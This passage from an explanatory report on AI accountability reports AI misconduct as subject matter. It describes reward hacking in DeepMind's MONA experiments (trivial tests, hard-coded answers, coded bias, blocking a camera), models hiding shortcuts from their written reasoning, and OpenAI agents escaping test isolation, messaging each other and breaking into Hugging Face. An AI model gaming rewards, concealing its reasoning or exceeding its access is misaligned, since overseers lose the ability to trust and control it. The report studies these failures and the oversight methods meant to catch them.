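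Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and they identified two mechanisms. In the first, the algorithms learn to use the price as a trigger. An algorithm cannot observe its rival's orders, but it can observe the price. If the price is $106.25 instead of the expected $105, the algorithm trades aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if unrelated orders do not move the price too much, because otherwise the algorithm cannot distinguish cheating from chance.

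In the second mechanism, traders become too cautious without any punishment. In a noisy market, an algorithm may place a large order, lose money through bad luck and stop placing large orders. If all the traders learn in the same way, they all become too cautious. The researchers have called the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Economists disagree about whether pricing algorithms coordinate or merely learn badly, and in this model both happen under different conditions.

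In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He counts 322 uses of it and its variants, and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. His complaint about the word is reasonable, and a court may well agree with him, but it does not change what the simulated traders did to prices. A better reason for caution is that a simulation cannot show how common such strategies are at real firms.

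European controls would probably miss a strategy like this. Each algorithm trades less than it profitably could, so it stays well within its limits and causes no disorder that would trigger a five-second alert. A firm's tests would not normally include its rival's algorithm, and the person who approved the firm's own algorithm would see only steady profits.

### What US bank regulators expect

US bank regulators rely more on guidance. Since 2011 they had advised banks on *model risk*, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 they replaced that advice, as announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and clear roles, and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors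 will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It would probably cover a trading model that used Q-learning, but it would not cover an agent built on a language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized this exclusion for leaving banks to work out the hardest questions themselves.

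Reuters reported in October that US regulators were already asking how banks approve and monitor agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents. It ranks uses by their possible consequences, so a simple agent that can start payments may count as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The controls described in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* include human approval for consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct significant actions. Another consideration, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), is whether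 the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework creates no new requirements, so a US bank has more freedom than a European trading firm to decide whether one named person must approve an agent.

### Can someone answer for a strategy they do not understand?

Naming a person to approve a trading system gives that person a reason to ask questions before it goes live. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that once software initiates trades, accountability should attach to the design of the system, because that is the decision that matters. It cites the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled US regulatory charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher modified live trading models without adequate oversight. A rule requiring firms to record who made and who approved each change is aimed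 at this kind of failure.

A firm can still name someone who does not know what the algorithm has learned. The EU regulation requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work, but it does not require the approver to explain a learned strategy. Such a person could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for behavior they had little control over.

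This objection is strong against blaming approvers for everything an algorithm does, but weaker against holding them accountable for the decision to use it. An approver who cannot read a neural network can still find out what its reward was, who tested it, what the tests left out and how quickly somebody could stop it, and can refuse to sign. This applies Porter's argument about delegation to the approver's decision to sign.

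The OCC's question about information, authority and practical ability is a good test of whether the arrangement is fair. The head of trading at the invented London bank had the authority to refuse the new version. They did not know that the test prices did not react to orders, but could have found out by asking the testing team one question. It would be fair to hold them accountable for not asking.

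It would be much less fair to hold the approver responsible if the algorithm had learned to hold back alongside a rival firm's algorithm. Neither firm's approver could have seen the other algorithm's orders or included that algorithm in a test. An exchange or a regulator can compare both firms' orders, so it is better placed than either approver to find that strategy.

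## An experiment in rewarding approved steps instead of results

The approvers at the invented London bank judged a trading algorithm that had already learned to spoof. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to bring that kind of judgment into training. In *MONA*, they rewarded systems for steps that looked useful to an overseer and gave a step no credit for its later results.

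MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it optimizes one step at a time. The foresight comes from the overseer, who judges how much each step is likely to help later. "Approval" means a number that a person or a model assigns to a step during training. This is much weaker than a recorded decision by someone with authority, so *score* is a better word.

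### How a step earns credit

The more credit an action earns, the more likely training makes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

credit(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ* *r*(*t* + 1) + *γ*² *r*(*t* + 2) + … + *γ*^(*T* − *t*) *r*(*T*)

Under MONA, it earns only:

credit(*t*) = *r*_I(*t*) + *r*_A(*t*)

- *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and *T* is the last step.
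- *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards.
- *r*_I(*t*) is the immediate reward, for what the step achieves right away.
- *r*_A(*t*) is the overseer's score for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the second step is the share of the agent's tests that the program passes. In the invented figures below, *γ* is 1 and writing tests has no immediate reward, so the first step's own reward is just the overseer's score.

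| First step | Overseer's score | Expected reward for the second step | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy to game, while MONA favours thorough ones. MONA also makes the overseer's job easier, because scoring trivial tests even slightly below thorough ones is enough to stop the trick. In ordinary training, the gap would have to be more than 0.4, and the overseer would probably score them that far apart only after recognising the trick.

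A MONA agent can still learn long plans if the overseer sees the value of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's scores reflect what an expert could go on to achieve from each position, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But the overseer has to judge how promising a step looks without checking what it led to, because a score based on results would bring later rewards back into training.

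### Code, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, giving both exactly the same rewards and changing only which steps got credit for them.

In the first, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It received a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests, minus a small penalty for length.

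After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, one agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. These agents later settled on repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant. Agents trained with MONA wrote better tests and working programs. They earned less training reward but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back. The paper shows these results as curves from ten training runs per method and does not report how often the trick occurred.

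Filan (2025) pointed out a weakness in this result while interviewing David Lindner, one of the researchers, on a podcast. Trivial tests are correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would not favour either. Lindner replied that the grader probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, as a human reviewer would, and that the team had not tried a grader without it. His defence is reasonable, but it means MONA needs an overseer that at least slightly favours the right step.

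The second setting was a loan office with made-up applicants. The agent summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, which was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, so a monitoring model penalised any hint of it in the summary.

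A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that ordinary training produced near-perfect scores, which should have been impossible without using nationality. MONA agents made about 70% of decisions correctly, the most possible without using it.

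The monitor almost never flagged the ordinary agents' summaries, because the summaries conveyed nationality through tone. One described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the new summary described an "extremely low margin". Making the same kind of change across many applications sharply reduced the ordinary agents' scores but left the MONA agents' scores unchanged. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still didn't mention it openly. They suspect the model's earlier training had already made it less likely to do so.

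Filan wondered why the MONA agents had not learned to pick up on accidental differences between summaries of Welsh and English applicants, since the second step would have rewarded that. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak and that stronger training might produce this behavior. The loan result therefore shows that MONA removed the reward for planting a signal, but it does not rule out a signal appearing anyway.

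The third setting was a toy world on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for double the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates in DeepMind's released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
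|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The overseer in this test was ideal, because the researchers calculated its scores from a strategy that already solved the task properly. They also used the grid to vary the agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead later rewards counted toward an action. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. In a separate run, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. This is good evidence that the method changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and doesn't only keep the agent from trying the trick.

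In all three settings, MONA earned less measured reward and came closer to what the designers wanted. These settings favor MONA as a test of how much useful reward it gives up, because the researchers built each one so that the extra reward came from cheating.

A fourth setting, which the researchers left out of the main results, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high spending limit, but went back to competing. They also competed under MONA. The researchers therefore have not shown that MONA affects coordination between rivals, which was the problem with the pricing algorithms.

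### No reward for plans the overseer cannot follow

The London bank's algorithm would be a good candidate for MONA. Its large sell orders earned nothing by themselves, but ordinary training gave them credit for the cheap purchases that followed. Under MONA, credit for a sell order would have to come from the overseer's score. Even an overseer who had never heard of spoofing would have little reason to give a high score to a large sell order from an algorithm that was trying to buy.

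Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. In ordinary training, an agent can gain from a step by influencing any later state or reward, but a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's score. Training therefore gives a MONA agent no incentive to pursue a multi-step plan if the overseer cannot see the point of the steps.

This helps accountability because training rewards a setup step only if an overseer judged it useful. If the bank kept the scores, an investigator could see which steps had scored well and ask what information the overseer had. An investigator couldn't do this for the refund agent's false damage reports, because no one had judged the method.

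However, the overseer in the code and loan tests was a language model, so an investigator would have to question the people who chose that model, wrote its instructions and decided how much the agent could do in one step. These people at least make few enough choices to record and sign each one. The agent's parameters would be as hard to interpret as before, and the agent might still pursue long plans for reasons unrelated to this stage of its training.

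### Christiano's proposal and the overseer's mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. The essay *Approval directed agents* contrasts them with machines that pursue their own goals, which had been the focus of most work on AI safety. A later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines an approval-directed agent as one that picks the action its operator would rate most highly "upon reflection".

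*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* explains that part of the appeal of such an agent is that it would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. The post adds that the idea is harder than it sounds, and treats it separately from the training methods Christiano proposed for building these agents.

MONA uses scores that an overseer actually gives instead of the opinion the operator would reach after reflection. Developers can train on these scores, but the scores reflect the overseer's mistakes.

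Richard Ngo raised this problem in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner. Suppose an agent is writing a book and the overseer approves the first paragraph after imagining how the rest will go. The overseer might imagine a bestseller without noticing that it would be propaganda for AI. The agent would then be rewarded for the first step of a harmful plan, even though it was trained to look only one step ahead. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could be optimal under MONA but thought the agent was unlikely to learn it, because the early steps would usually look odd to a person and score lower than ordinary ones.

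Filan narrowed the dangerous case to an overseer who foresees the gain from a bad plan but misses the wrongdoing. For example, the overseer might correctly predict that a new corporate structure will be profitable without seeing that the profit depends on something improper. An overseer who does not foresee the gain will not reward the plan, and neither will one who foresees both the gain and the wrongdoing. Lindner considered the dangerous case rare when a person thinks a plan through, but agreed that it could happen if the scores came from a prediction market, where traders bet on the result.

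An experiment in the original paper supports Filan's concern. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan test, replacing the overseer's judgment with a forecast. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and its result became the summary's score. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through tone, and nationality again influenced the decisions. Many companies would be tempted to score steps similarly, by forecasting profit or sales, because forecasts are cheaper than careful judgment and easier to defend. More accurate forecasts would make the method more like ordinary training.

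### Bad single steps

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the code test, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, describes hard-coded test answers as a common form of cheating by current agents.

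Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect and less harmful, since the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer. That depends on how long a step is. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and score its approach, rather than let it work for a day and score the result. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. By this standard, an hour is far too long for a coding agent with full access to a computer, and one shell command may be too long as well.

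A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether agents would learn to impress the overseer without getting anything done. One person replied that if an agent were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. They also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would catch simple errors while still hiding the long-term outcome. This seems right for weak agents doing familiar tasks, but it is less reassuring when the overseer cannot recognize a mistake even after seeing its immediate result.

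### Good strategies that nobody would have approved

The researchers use the board game Go to illustrate what MONA might lose. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have predicted its value.

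Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it, so a top player might have given it a decent score. Filan thinks some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people could see their value only after following the game for about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. It would test how much performance is lost by rewarding approved steps much better than the three original settings, because nobody needs to second-guess winning as the reward in Go.

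Lindner expects MONA systems to exceed their overseers by a useful margin, since people can recognise a good research proposal that they could not have written. But Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring. They developed it for future systems, in which people might be unable to detect cheating.

Developers already score intermediate steps when they train models to reason, a practice called process supervision. Lindner notes that they usually still add these scores over the whole task, which preserves the incentive for multi-step tricks. The ordinary agents in the code and loan tests received such step scores and still cheated.

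Two publications give developers reasons to keep rewarding results as well as approved steps. *VeriGate* (2026) observes that rewards for correct answers are hard to game if the checker is reliable, whereas a model that scores steps can be biased and gamed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. These are serious objections to MONA in mathematics, where software can check the answer. They carry less weight for a task like running a business, where the system may game the measured result.

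*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions under which step rewards, added up over a task, lead to the best outcome. Roughly, the rewards must rank the best action above any worse one. Comparing rankings also helps explain MONA's benefit and its drawback. In the example with the tests, the overseer rightly ranked thorough tests first, although trivial tests earned the highest final reward. The overseer would have been wrong about an opening move that no human understood. An organisation that adopts MONA is betting that disagreements in which the overseer is right will matter more than those in which the overseer is wrong.

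The approach also depends on how good an overseer the organisation can provide. Heath tested this on the camera task by replacing the ideal scores with those of a simple trained model. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath cautions that these were small pilots, mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and that an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. The overseer also learned to estimate how likely each action was to be part of a hack from examples of a task whose hack was already known. It would lack such examples in practice, because MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

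## Google's training accident and what a model's written reasoning records

The scores in a system like MONA show why an overseer liked a step, but not why the agent took it. Many language models now generate *written reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can run to thousands of words and looks like a record of the model's reasons. If the invented refund agent had worked this way, it might have written "no photo, so file as transit damage" before paying a claim, and an analyst could have searched for that phrase. Whether an investigator can rely on such text depends on whether it reflects what caused the action and on how training has affected what the model writes.

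### A penalty in the wrong place

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, such as hard-coding the test answers. Google did not use the run for any model it released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

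| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is a change in what the model wrote. Anyone who tracked only that number would have thought the model was behaving better, when its solutions were looking more like shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the model would have left 112 unmentioned at the start and 459 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to 801. That drop is far smaller than 61%, perhaps because the model also used fewer such terms for each shortcut it mentioned.

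An invented example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.6 on average, and a shortcut scores 1, minus a penalty of 0.8 if the grader spots it. The grader spots 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 20% of those it doesn't mention. A mentioned shortcut then scores 0.28 on average, which is worse than honest work, as the designers intended. But an unmentioned shortcut scores 0.84 on average, so training favours it over both honest work and mentioned shortcuts.

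In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from one small run. Google also presumably had to recognise the unmentioned shortcuts from the solutions, so 36.4% is too low if it missed some.

Google's training run accidentally caused an effect that OpenAI had already produced on purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" about cheating, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model stopped stating its intent.

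### Do models mention what influenced them?

Even without such a penalty, a model's written reasoning may not accurately show what caused its output. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses it in its instructions to models. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that had no effect or omits ones that did.

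In the best-known test for omissions in a model's reasoning, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Claude mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

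Those models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 498 questions with misleading hints to 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. For 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, it compared the model's reasoning with the answer shown to the user. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. As the title suggests, the concern is that the reasoning contains something the answer leaves out, so a company that stores only its agent's answers may be discarding the more informative text. The study probably counts some cases in which the hint had no effect, since a model could have chosen the same wrong answer without it.

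A model's written reasoning can still be informative when it does not mention a hint. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Hint tests therefore probably overstate how often written reasoning is unfaithful.

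Another approach, described in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), is to insert an error into the model's written reasoning and check whether its later output changes. If the answer stays the same, the model did not depend on that part of the text. The paper finds that the role of the text varies with task difficulty. This makes sense because a model may need written reasoning to complete a long calculation but has little need for it when it can answer immediately. Hint tests mostly use exam questions, so their results may not apply to an agent that works for hours.

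### Keeping the text out of training

If penalising a model's reasoning changes what it writes about its conduct more than the conduct itself, developers should grade only its actions and final answer during training, not its reasoning. They can still monitor the reasoning. If a monitor finds a shortcut there, engineers can fix the task that made it possible, as long as they do not penalise the model for what the monitor found.

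Google and OpenAI have both adopted this policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google also urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. OpenAI wrote in a May 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that it still aims to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. Both statements are weaker than a promise, and neither company has given outsiders a way to check whether it follows the policy.

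Anthropic's position is less clear. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the company disclosed a technical error, which had exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller exposure. Calling these errors implies that Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning out of the reward, but Redwood notes that preserving the reasoning was not a top priority for the company, whose safety case did not rely on it much. Researchers from all three companies signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it, but the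 paper does not bind their employers.

How much harm the accidents did is uncertain. OpenAI's May post also reported accidental grading of reasoning. The company found no clear drop in the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an external review, said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. Google's run had a worse outcome, but it penalised exactly the behaviour that the reasoning would have revealed. Accidentally exposing the reasoning to a reward for something else may do much less harm.

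Checking for this mistake takes little work. Redwood Research suggests that someone read 100 random examples of what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The smaller Anthropic exposure affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare faults, engineers can change the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks, and speculates that nobody was directly responsible for checking every training task. If so, this was another case of many hands, and making one person responsible for the check would have been an easy fix.

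Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep it faithful. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a task that a model could complete only by cheating. The researchers penalised the model for discussing the cheating in its visible output, and it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which the grader never saw. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training can favour reasoning that rationalises a rewarded action even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is still worthwhile because it removes the most direct pressure on the text, but a developer that does so cannot assume the text is faithful.

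### Best evidence of intent, or testimony to check?

People who consider written reasoning the best available evidence of intent can point to how explicit it often is. OpenAI reported in 2025 that models often wrote plainly that they planned to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Its researchers had another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning, and the accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, describes this as very effective at finding reward hacking. Actions alone can be much harder to judge. A person might need days to find a trick in 10,000 lines of code, and the code would not show whether it was deliberate. According to thezvi, Google also calls monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

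Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted also has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, like the Replit agent's apology, because it could have influenced the action. An investigator can read it later if somebody stored it.

Others treat the reasoning as testimony, which an investigator has to check against what the model did. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this view. The institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records of another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. The reviewer missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. A plausible account of an action may have made the reviewer less suspicious of it, or related models may share blind spots, a risk the institute raised. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the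 reviewer did worse, so the figures are little evidence of how other reviewers would perform. In other studies that Exame mentions, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

The testimony view is safer for an investigator, but it is no reason to discount an admission. If a model wrote that it would fake a test result and then faked it, the text is strong evidence that the result was no accident. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence of good conduct, and Google's figures illustrate how much weaker it can become. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions are shortcuts and the reasoning for honest solutions never mentions one. At the 11.2% rate, 22 shortcuts would go unmentioned, so 2.7% of the solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would still be shortcuts. At 36.4%, 73 would go unmentioned, and the share would be 8.3%. An investigator who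 did not know that the developer had penalised the reasoning would therefore trust the absence of an admission too much, which is a good reason to record what the grader could see during training.

An investigator can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, then rerunning the model to see whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the refund agent wrote that it paid a claim because the carrier had reported damage, the investigator could remove the carrier's report and resubmit the claim, and if the agent still paid, the report was not the reason. Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar test when they changed only the nationality in their loan applications.

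### Reading internal activity

A second source of evidence about motive is *interpretability*, the study of the numbers a model computes internally while producing text. It could become more important as models do more of their work outside the written reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step text, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The trade publication Forkast describes Astra's reasoning as significantly less legible than its predecessor's.

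Anthropic used tools that translate Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity into words, and some of the translations were about how a grader would check the work. The blogger akulakov quotes one in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*: "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions". None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in 8% of episodes, but that does not establish that the exposure caused the omission.

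Akulakov concludes that the model reasoned about deception internally and left no visible record. The quoted translation doesn't fully support this, because considering what a grader checks is not in itself deceptive. The translation could also be wrong, since it is a tool's description of the numbers that represent the model's internal activity. Researchers can test it by altering that activity and seeing whether the model then acts differently. Without that test, a translation can usefully guide an investigation but is weak evidence of motive. It does show that written reasoning may be incomplete even when it looks clean.

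Interpretability research has not yet answered many questions about why a particular agent misbehaved. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that after two of OpenAI's coding agents acted against their instructions, the company had their reasoning but no "satisfying explanation", and planned to probe the models' internal activity. Probing it requires access to the models' parameters. A company that rents an agent from a developer can read whatever reasoning the developer shares, but usually has to rely on the developer to examine anything else.

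## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: what the company knew and when

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. More than six weeks earlier, one team at OpenAI had seen signs of agents evading their restrictions, and two weeks earlier, on-call staff had traced similar behaviour to the same test. OpenAI kept the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are good evidence of what the agents did, but there is much less evidence of why the people who saw the warnings did not stop the test.

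### Rewarded shortcuts and impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused some of it.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause. The company searched the written reasoning from the research model's training and found that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak points more often as training went on. Some of these attempts earned a high reward, which reinforced the behavior. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website had no option to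 set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to reward. That is a reasonable defence of rewarding an agent for a quicker calculation, but not of rewarding it for taking over the machine it is working on.

The agents also had no acceptable way to give up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators have warned that some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that OpenAI let work longer were also more likely to join in. The company now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

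Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but their reasoning shows they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so cheating by breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI already used software to monitor models' reasoning for misconduct during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitor after learning what to look for. Still, leaving the tests unmonitored was a human choice or oversight. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who was responsible.

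### The warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
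| 5 July | Leaders handling a security incident | Dealt with damage to an internal service, unaware of the message board's significance |
| 7 July | Unnamed | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents | Broke into Hugging Face's systems, without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
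| 19 July | OpenAI security staff | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Linked the intrusion to its own models and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed its involvement publicly |

The entry for 27 June may be the most important, and it appears only in the longer technical report. The on-call staff knew which test the agents came from and that the agents were communicating. The test was about hacking, so the staff may have thought the strange network activity was part of it. But eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

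The company had the relevant facts, but different people held them at different times, as at the invented retailer, so the problem of many hands applied to knowledge too. European trading rules address part of this problem by requiring a disabled strategy to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. OpenAI gave a date for the restart in its account but did not say who approved it.

OpenAI has partly accepted that it should have acted sooner. It wrote in its shorter account that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". Investigators found no agent that alerted OpenAI, and only a handful that considered doing so in their reasoning, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

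The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models had shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

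### Six days of outside review

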